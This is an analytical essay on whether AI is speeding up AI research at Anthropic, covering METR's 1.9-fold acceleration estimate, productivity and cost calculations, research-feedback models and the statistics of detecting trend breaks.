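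METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year, it would now be rising by about 28.

METR's estimate relies partly on models that the public can't use. These include three that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

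Press accounts give several ranges for the acceleration, because they describe different things:

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index, with its statistical uncertainty |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth, with different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | The result when METR included other companies' models |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks |

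The last row is a judgement based on all the evidence, not a calculation. METR's staff disagreed, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. Most who worked on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing.

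METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, so that a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use. Whether one year of faster progress is enough to establish a lasting change is a separate statistical question.

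### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

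People still direct most of this research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them rather than completing research by itself, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

The public can't check how METR arrived at 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the complete evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing the causes of the acceleration would harm the company commercially and help others go faster.

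METR has some independence from the companies it studies. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish also said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

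A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning sign if AI automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic's share-sale filing says only that the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

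### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This index measures who does the work, not how much progress it produces. If agents take over routine jobs such as cleaning data, Claude's share can rise quickly while difficult decisions take as long as before. The share can also rise because agents run many small experiments that no researcher would have bothered with. Those experiments may be useful, but they don't replace an equal amount of human research.

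OpenAI has published more about how its agents perform on real research tasks. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But longer tasks were still harder to delegate. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, so a reported success was often the joint work of an agent and a person.

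In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's time horizon. This is a good reason not to read METR's result as a doubling of progress on all kinds of work, but it doesn't contradict the result, because agents that handle only short tasks can still speed up researchers who have many short tasks to do. The evidence also leaves out Anthropic, which Naam says has not published comparable data.

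OpenAI's figures also show that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be $600,000, twice the junior researcher's salary that METR assumed for the speedrun. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since list prices normally include a profit margin.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold, but we can infer little from this about its total spending on agents. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but it could have ended at 2 percent or 80 percent.

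### What workers report and what trials find

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR's doubling. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

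Redwood Research had already judged an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely to be true. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test of such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that the company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast, in thinking, writing and meetings as well as programming.

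People can easily and honestly report a speedup that is larger than the gain in the value of their work. A researcher who used to make one chart may now ask an agent for ten, and so make charts ten times as fast. If two of the ten are useful, the value of the work has only doubled. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

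The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on established open-source projects. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers chose 246 tasks from their own work and expected most to take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

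The trial shows that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. It provides little evidence of the size of the effect in late 2026, because the tools have improved greatly and the developers knew their projects unusually well.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but selection bias made the results hard to interpret. Developers who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse a trial that makes them do half their tasks without it. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to five others with the same workload. It cuts the group's total working time by 25 percent, but if the first five refuse to take part, even a perfectly conducted trial will find no effect. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how AI currently affects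 productivity.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on self-reporting. According to METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers surveyed in early 2026 reported that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that these estimates may be too high as well.

No published trial measures how much the agents of late 2026 speed up researchers at a leading laboratory. The survey figure is more believable than the 12-fold figure as an estimate for technical workers in general. But the survey is several months older and covers people without access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

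### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

The amount of code a lab produces is a poor measure of how much research it does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

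Eight times as much code could lead to a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code has an exponent of only one third, output doubles. The gain is smaller still if agents write longer programs for the same purpose or produce code that nobody would have paid a person to write. Kwa presents his conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

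Cotra uses a similar calculation to relate how fast researchers work to how fast models improve. If training compute and better methods each normally account for half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. If methods normally account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding those methods, so researchers must work nine times as fast to find them three times as fast. The table extends her calculation to other weights. It assumes no crowding, which is reasonable if AI makes each researcher faster instead of adding researchers.

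| Share of normal progress from better methods | Necessary speed-up in methods | Uplift needed if labour has 70% of the weight | Uplift needed if labour has 50% | Uplift needed if labour has 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| Half | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |

The last column seems the most realistic, because the leading laboratories spend much more on computing than on staff. If it is, even the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees report would not double progress.

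More experimental compute could explain part of the difference. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew 4.9-fold in a year, as fast as its spending on research and training compute, instead of the usual threefold, it would end the year 63 percent above the old trend. If compute has half the weight in research effort, that increase would raise research effort by only 28 percent. This supports METR's view that compute is not the main explanation.

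The faster pace is harder to keep up than to reach, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift by now may need to be about 10-fold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's employees report a similar figure, but the agreement is weak support because Cotra's estimate assumes the doubling and the employees' figure comes from informal polls.

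The necessary uplift is much larger with the estimates of the return to research (r) from earlier years. Suppose r is 1, there is no crowding, and algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year. If methods improve three times as fast for a year, efficiency rises 27-fold instead of threefold, so ideas become nine times as hard to find as they would otherwise have been. To keep improving at triple speed, the laboratory then needs 3 × 9, or 27, times its usual research effort. If labour has half the weight, that requires an uplift of 27², or 729.

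Nobody claims an uplift close to 729. Either the return to research at Anthropic is well above 1, or the index overstates how much its methods have improved, or the earlier pace was unusually slow. If r were 5, as estimated for computer chips, the uplift needed after a year would be about 22. So METR's finding is surprising even if we believe most of what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity.

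### Faster progress, progress per researcher and progress per dollar

"AI has made research more productive" can mean faster progress, more progress per human researcher, or more progress per dollar. The first two can be true while the third is false if spending grows faster than progress. In a hypothetical laboratory, for example, each researcher uses agents that cost $600,000 in the second year.

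| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| Spending on researchers | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 2 times |
| Spending on experimental compute | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | 3.5 times |
| Spending on AI agents | almost none | $1.2 billion | – |
| Total research spending | $1.5 billion | $5.7 billion | 3.8 times |
| Index points from larger training runs | 7 | 7 | same |
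| Index points from better methods | 8 | 23 | 2.9 times |
| Total index points gained | 15 | 30 | 2 times |
| Points from better methods per 1,000 researchers | 8 | 11.5 | 1.4 times |
| Points from better methods per $1 billion | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 times |

Progress has doubled, and each researcher contributes 44 percent more to it, but each dollar buys 24 percent less progress. If computing also became cheaper, research effort grew faster than spending, so progress per unit of effort fell by more than 24 percent.

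AI may still have been well worth its cost, even though a dollar of research buys less than it did the year before. Without agents, the laboratory would have spent $4.5 billion in the second year. If its methods had improved at the old pace, it would have gained 8 points, or 1.8 per billion dollars. With agents, it gains 4.0 points per billion dollars, more than twice as much.

Rough figures for Anthropic show a similar pattern, although even the second claim is uncertain. Its total staff grew 2.7-fold in a year, while its index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company gained about 30 percent fewer points per employee. If we count only better methods, which Cotra estimates arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the change in progress per employee is between a 7 percent fall and an 11 percent rise. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly than total staff, in which case progress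 per researcher fell less, or rose more, than these figures.

Research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, probably fell. Anthropic's research effort grew roughly 3.2- to 4.1-fold before any adjustment for computing prices, depending on how much weight computing is given. If methods now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, productivity fell by between 6 and 39 percent. It would have fallen by about 70 to 75 percent if progress had stayed at its old pace. The true fall may be larger, because these estimates combine records that cover different periods. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart, so effort probably grew by more than a year's worth between them.

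Individual researchers face a similar calculation. Suppose a researcher costs $1,200 a day, or eight hours at $150 an hour, and also uses $2,400 worth of agents. Together they cost three times as much as the researcher alone, so the agents pay off only if they more than triple the value of the researcher's work. If agents cost the company a third of their list price, a gain of 67 percent is enough to break even, which is within the range reported in METR's survey. Laboratories may also accept a higher cost per discovery to release a better model before their competitors.

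### When would the gains sustain themselves?

Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra argues that this feedback could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

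Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point currently makes it about 9 percent more productive. If AI labour counts as research effort, these percentages describe the extra effort a laboratory gets from more capable AI.

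The threshold follows from two earlier estimates. With r at 1, 10 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 10 percent more efficient. At 6.5 ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency, that adds about 0.65 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.65 points must generate at least another 10 percent of research effort:

10 percent ÷ 0.65 = about 15 percent per ECI point

At 9 percent per point, the 0.65 points add only 5.9 percent to research effort. The next round adds 3.4 percent, and the one after that 2 percent. Including the first 10 percent, the rounds raise effort by about 24 percent in total before the process stops. At 16 percent per point, each round would be larger than the one before.

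Progress can double without reaching this threshold, so METR's doubling is not evidence that the gains have become self-sustaining. If staff, chips and training compute keep growing at their usual rates, feedback of 9 percent per point eventually makes overall progress 2.4 times as fast. Each round of feedback adds 0.585 times as much as the last, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.585) is 2.4.

Even 9 percent per point is a high requirement. If the ECI normally rises by 15 points a year, progress at 2.4 times that pace would add 36 points, and AI would have to multiply research effort about 26-fold every year. Self-reports suggest weaker feedback. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast while the best models gained 35 ECI points, each point added about 7 percent to effective labour, or 3.5 percent to research effort if labour has half the weight. If the true speedup was only twofold, each point added about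 1 percent to research effort.

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.7 times in Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If he means the same kind of feedback, his estimate implies that each ECI point currently adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. In the long run, that would make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, slightly less than the low end of METR's judgement. Naam's estimate fits the evidence on uplift better, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate fits METR's doubling better. The doubling isn't enough to settle which estimate is more accurate, because it comes from a benchmark index and most of the evidence for its cause is secret.

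The threshold of 15 percent is also uncertain. It equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the number of ECI points that better methods add each year. If effort grows threefold a year (a continuous rate of 1.10), the threshold is 21 percent if better methods add 5.2 points and 12 percent if they add 9. For 9 percent to be enough, better methods would have to add about 12 of the usual 15 points a year, leaving only about 3 for the large growth in training compute.

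The feedback could also become stronger as agents take over more of the work. As long as people choose the experiments and check the results, faster agents eventually spend much of their time waiting for people. If agents could do those steps reliably too, the next ECI point might add much more research effort than the last one, though agents would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

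## Can two or three years of data show a lasting change?

Two or three years of data can show that AI progress has sped up, but not that the faster pace will last. There is fairly good evidence that it sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. The evidence for another speedup in late 2025 comes mostly from one company's own scores.

### How precise is a fitted trend?

To measure the pace of progress, analysts usually fit a straight line to the scores of successive leading models. The slope of the line is the yearly gain. Individual models land above or below the line, so the slope is uncertain. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake, is

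standard error of slope = σ ÷ √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here σ is the typical distance of a score from the line, tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, and t̄ is the average release date. For n releases spread evenly over T years, the error is roughly σ × √12 ÷ (T × √n). Doubling the length of the record halves the error, while doubling the number of releases reduces it by only 29 percent.

Suppose an index rose 15 points a year for two years, with eight releases and a typical scatter of 3 points around the trend. The standard error of that slope is 1.6 points a year. Suppose the company then releases a model every two months. The table gives the chance that a standard test, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would detect a faster pace.

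| Length of new record | Releases | Standard error of new slope | Chance of detecting a doubled slope | Chance of detecting a slope 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 8.0 | 45% | 8% |
| 8 months | 5 | 5.7 | 72% | 12% |
| 12 months | 7 | 3.4 | 98% | 22% |
| 24 months | 13 | 1.3 | over 99% | 57% |

Under these conditions, one year of data is enough to detect a doubling, but two years may not be enough to detect a 30 percent rise. Even unlimited new data would raise the chance of detecting that rise to only about 80 percent, because the slope before the change is also uncertain.

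A change is harder to detect in real data. If the scatter were 6 points, the chance of detecting a doubling after a year would drop to about half. Successive models from one company also share data and methods, so when one beats the trend, the next probably will too. Even without the larger scatter, if this made both standard errors 40 percent larger, the chance of detection would fall from 98 percent to about 80.

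Releases are also uneven. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Growth rates calculated from models released so close together are very unreliable. If two scores two months apart are each typically off by 3 points, the yearly rate calculated from them is typically off by about 25 points a year.

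### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The table assumes that the analyst knew in advance when the new trend would begin. In practice, people look for an acceleration because recent scores seem high, and they can then choose the starting date that makes the new slope steepest. If they tried ten unrelated dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 percent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

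Tests designed for an unknown break date allow for this by requiring a larger difference between the slopes, often about three standard errors instead of two. With this stricter threshold, the chance of detecting a doubling in the example would be 32 percent instead of 72 percent after eight months, and 84 percent instead of 98 percent after a year.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in spring 2026, illustrate the problem. The company split the trend in its own version of the ECI at several earlier models and compared the slopes before and after each split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model, puts the later slope at 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only about 1 point above the line through eight earlier models, back on the old trend, according to a passage from Anthropic's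 report on that model in the forum discussion *Over eight months of progress in two*. Opus 4.7 doesn't disprove an acceleration among the most capable models, but the high ratios depended heavily on a single model.

Forecasts based on that model also varied widely. The post that began *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's score into a 50 percent time horizon of 87 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours from the same index. He expected an 80 percent time horizon of around six hours, but METR later measured about three, according to Naam. That was still about three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

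### The break of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, using a method that partly guards against hindsight. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematical benchmarks, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

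Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line predicted WeirdML V2 best. These results held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that fills in the days between releases so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

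Epoch AI could not determine whether progress is still accelerating, or how fast, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines. The curves and the lines give very different forecasts. Suppose an index gained 30 points last year. Over the next three years, it will gain 90 points if its slope has doubled once and now stays the same, but 420 if the yearly gain doubles every year.

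The cause of the break is also uncertain. Around the same time, companies began training their models with more reinforcement learning and running them with more computing power. The break came before AI systems did much AI research, so it is not evidence that AI has made research more productive.

### Doubling times over different periods

METR's time horizon appears to grow faster when the record begins later. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives these doubling times:

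| Start of record | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The forum post *METR Time Horizons* assigns the two faster rates to models from 2024–2025 and from 2025 alone.)

The table's three measurements are not independent, because the longer periods include the shorter ones. The starting date also matters a lot. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the time horizons of leading models stayed at about four minutes. Starting the record in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of this slow year.

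Individual estimates can be very uncertain. METR initially gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. It attributed that limit to noise from too few test results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two figures are two doublings apart, or about six months of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

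In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is large for a single model but has little effect on the trend, because it is only about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days for two years, cutting the final value by 20 percent would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days. Also in March, Alexander Barry examined how modelling choices affect the estimates in one of METR's *Notes*.

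The ECI gives a rough check on these rates. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 122 days, which is closer to the 131-day figure than to the 89-day one. Results from newer models may not show which rate is right, because METR's longest task takes only about 30 hours, according to Todd.

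### A price trend that changes direction

Price data from different periods can support opposite conclusions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price of AI changes at a fixed level of capability. It fits an equation relating price to capability within a window of several months, then moves the window forward one month at a time.

The price of a completed task rose at an annual rate of about 120 percent when measured with seven-month windows, but fell at an annual rate of 38 percent with 13-month windows. The index can't begin until the first window is full, so the seven-month result also covers a longer period, September 2025 to July 2026, while the 13-month result covers March to July 2026.

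Neither result establishes whether there was a rise or a fall. The 95 percent interval runs from a 15 percent fall to a 475 percent rise for the shorter window, and from a 77 percent fall to an 86 percent rise for the longer one. The number of tokens each model uses per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. In a November 2026 revision of the paper, Zhu withdrew an earlier finding about the price per task. The revised results don't contradict the 13-fold yearly fall that Emberson and Roodman reported, because Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on which Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier depends.

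Prices per token give a firmer result. They fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. But half of the decline came in two months, when new models entered the market, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. The yearly fall is 35 percent if the record starts one month later and 52 percent if it ends one month later. The second figure is higher only because Zhu's source of prices changed in that extra month. Among the 203 models with prices from both sources, the median change was zero.

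### Why public and internal scores disagree

The highest public ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 points since 2024. In roughly the same period, METR found that Anthropic's internal index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

These results may conflict less than they seem. The public rate depends on the scores of only two models. If each score is typically 3 points from the trend, the 95 percent range for that rate is about 8 to 24 points a year. This range overlaps slightly with METR's, since its upper end is 1.6 times the old trend and METR's interval starts at 1.5 times.

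A low starting rate, one of METR's caveats, explains little of the difference. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. That is close to the public rate. Multiplying 13.6 by 1.9 gives about 26 points a year. The comparison with the public rate is rough because, according to Todd, Anthropic set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did.

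Unreleased models explain more of the difference, but probably not most of it. thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace could fit the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out. But including the newest of them raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9. If Anthropic always released models a fixed number of months after training them, public scores would lag behind internal ones but rise just as fast. Unreleased models could explain the whole difference between 26 and 16 points only if their lead over public models had grown by 10 points in a year, which equals seven or eight months of public progress.

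A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with a model every two months, and also jumps by 8 points halfway through the year. A line fitted to that year's seven models has a slope of 25 points a year, about 1.7 times the true rate. If progress continues at the old pace for another year, a line fitted to both years has a slope of 19, or 1.3 times the true rate. If the pace had doubled, both lines would have a slope of 30.

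An unusually large training run could produce a jump of this size. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Based on the estimates given earlier, a fivefold increase in training compute adds 6 to 10 ECI points. However, METR rules out faster growth in compute as the cause.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier until it takes the lead. According to Todd, Mythos Preview was on trend for the industry but represented six months of progress in two for Anthropic. One of his readers pointed out that both comparisons used Anthropic's own scores, so a difference in the benchmarks can't explain why the results differ. METR's estimate was also lower, at 1.4 times, when it included other companies, which fits this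 explanation. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should slow once it leads.

The choice of benchmarks probably also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other work by agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the highest scores. Two indexes can rank models almost identically and still show different rates of improvement. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate at which prices fell roughly halved under two of three statistical methods.

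Catching up and the choice of benchmarks probably explain much of the disagreement, and unreleased models probably add to it. Anthropic may well have accelerated, especially in programming and research tasks with clear goals. The evidence that the whole field has become twice as fast is much weaker.

### How a temporary spurt happens

Progress can speed up when researchers find a neglected part of training, then slow down once they have used up the easy gains. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this may have happened with reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025.

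Suppose a company uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Its total training compute grows fourfold a year, while its compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold a year. Reinforcement learning's share of the total rises to 5 percent after one year and 25 percent after two, and at that rate it would pass 100 percent before the end of the third. Once the share reaches 100 percent, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total.

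*METR Time Horizons* predicted that during 2026 or 2027, time horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still make them about ten times as long as the old trend would have. If the pace then slowed as predicted, models would keep that lead but would no longer improve faster than the old trend.

One reader of the post saw this pattern in the 80 percent time horizon, which barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly until OpenAI's o3 model and then returned to its earlier slope. Another replied that the 50 percent time horizon had not slowed in the same way.

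OpenAI's data suggest that progress came from different parts of training at different times. The company published how well its models predict unfamiliar text after pretraining, before any later training. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of the progress in between therefore came from later training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is a measurement error, and OpenAI says it had little text for the test.

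AI assistance can cause a spurt in the same way if it speeds up only some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent in launching them and 25 percent in writing the software that runs finished models. Suppose researchers spend a third of their time on monitoring. If agents made monitoring ten times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of 1.4. Even if monitoring took no time, the factor would be only 1.5.

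If ideas are getting harder to find, progress then slows again, as it does after any one-time increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that self-sustaining feedback can weaken later. For example, AI agents may lack the judgement for some parts of research, or laboratories may run short of data or experimental compute.

However, a series of spurts can add up to a long period of fast progress if agents master another part of research just as the gains from the last one run out.

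### Two earlier accelerations

Past accelerations lasted longer than the current AI record, and even then people found it hard to tell whether they would continue. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 3 percent a year until 2004, as companies made and adopted better information technology. Growth then fell back to roughly its old rate. The faster growth lasted nine years, and economists took about another decade to agree that it had ended. In 2016, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf were still investigating the question in a paper called *Does the United States have a productivity slowdown or a measurement problem?*

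In the late 1990s, chipmakers began to introduce smaller transistors about every two years instead of every three. Around 2001, the industry forecast a return to the three-year schedule, but the faster pace lasted more than a decade. Intel kept to roughly two years until the early 2010s, and acknowledged only in 2015 that the time between generations had grown to about two and a half years.

The faster growth in productivity was temporary, while the faster shrinking of transistors lasted long enough to transform the industry. In both cases, nobody could have told from the first two or three years of data whether the acceleration would last.

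### The record of research effort is even shorter

Progress can also speed up because research effort grows faster. Suppose the return to research, r, is 1 and a laboratory triples its effort every year. If it starts increasing effort ninefold a year instead, its algorithms will eventually improve twice as fast (in continuously compounded terms), even though the relation between effort and progress hasn't changed.

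Testing for a lasting change in that relation therefore requires good records of effort from before and after the break. The public record of OpenAI's spending on research compute is an estimate for 2024 and a projection for 2025. For Anthropic, it is mainly comparisons between parts of 2025 and 2026. A straight line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no scatter for estimating the error.

The available figures suggest that faster growth in staff and computing does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Before adjusting for computing prices, its research effort grew about 3.2- to 4.1-fold in a year. That is a continuously compounded growth rate only 6 to 28 percent higher than the rate for the usual threefold growth.

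But these figures leave out most AI labour. If AI agents raised total effort by a further factor of 2.2 to 2.8, total effort would have grown ninefold. In the long run, that would be enough to double the pace at which methods improve, even with no change in the return to research. Anthropic has not published how much its agents contributed.

Computing prices add more uncertainty. If Anthropic's average price for computing in the third quarter of 2026 was 30 percent lower than a year earlier, its research effort grew 5.2-fold; if the price was 20 percent higher, the effort grew 3.6-fold. Both estimates give computing 70 percent of the weight and still leave out AI labour.
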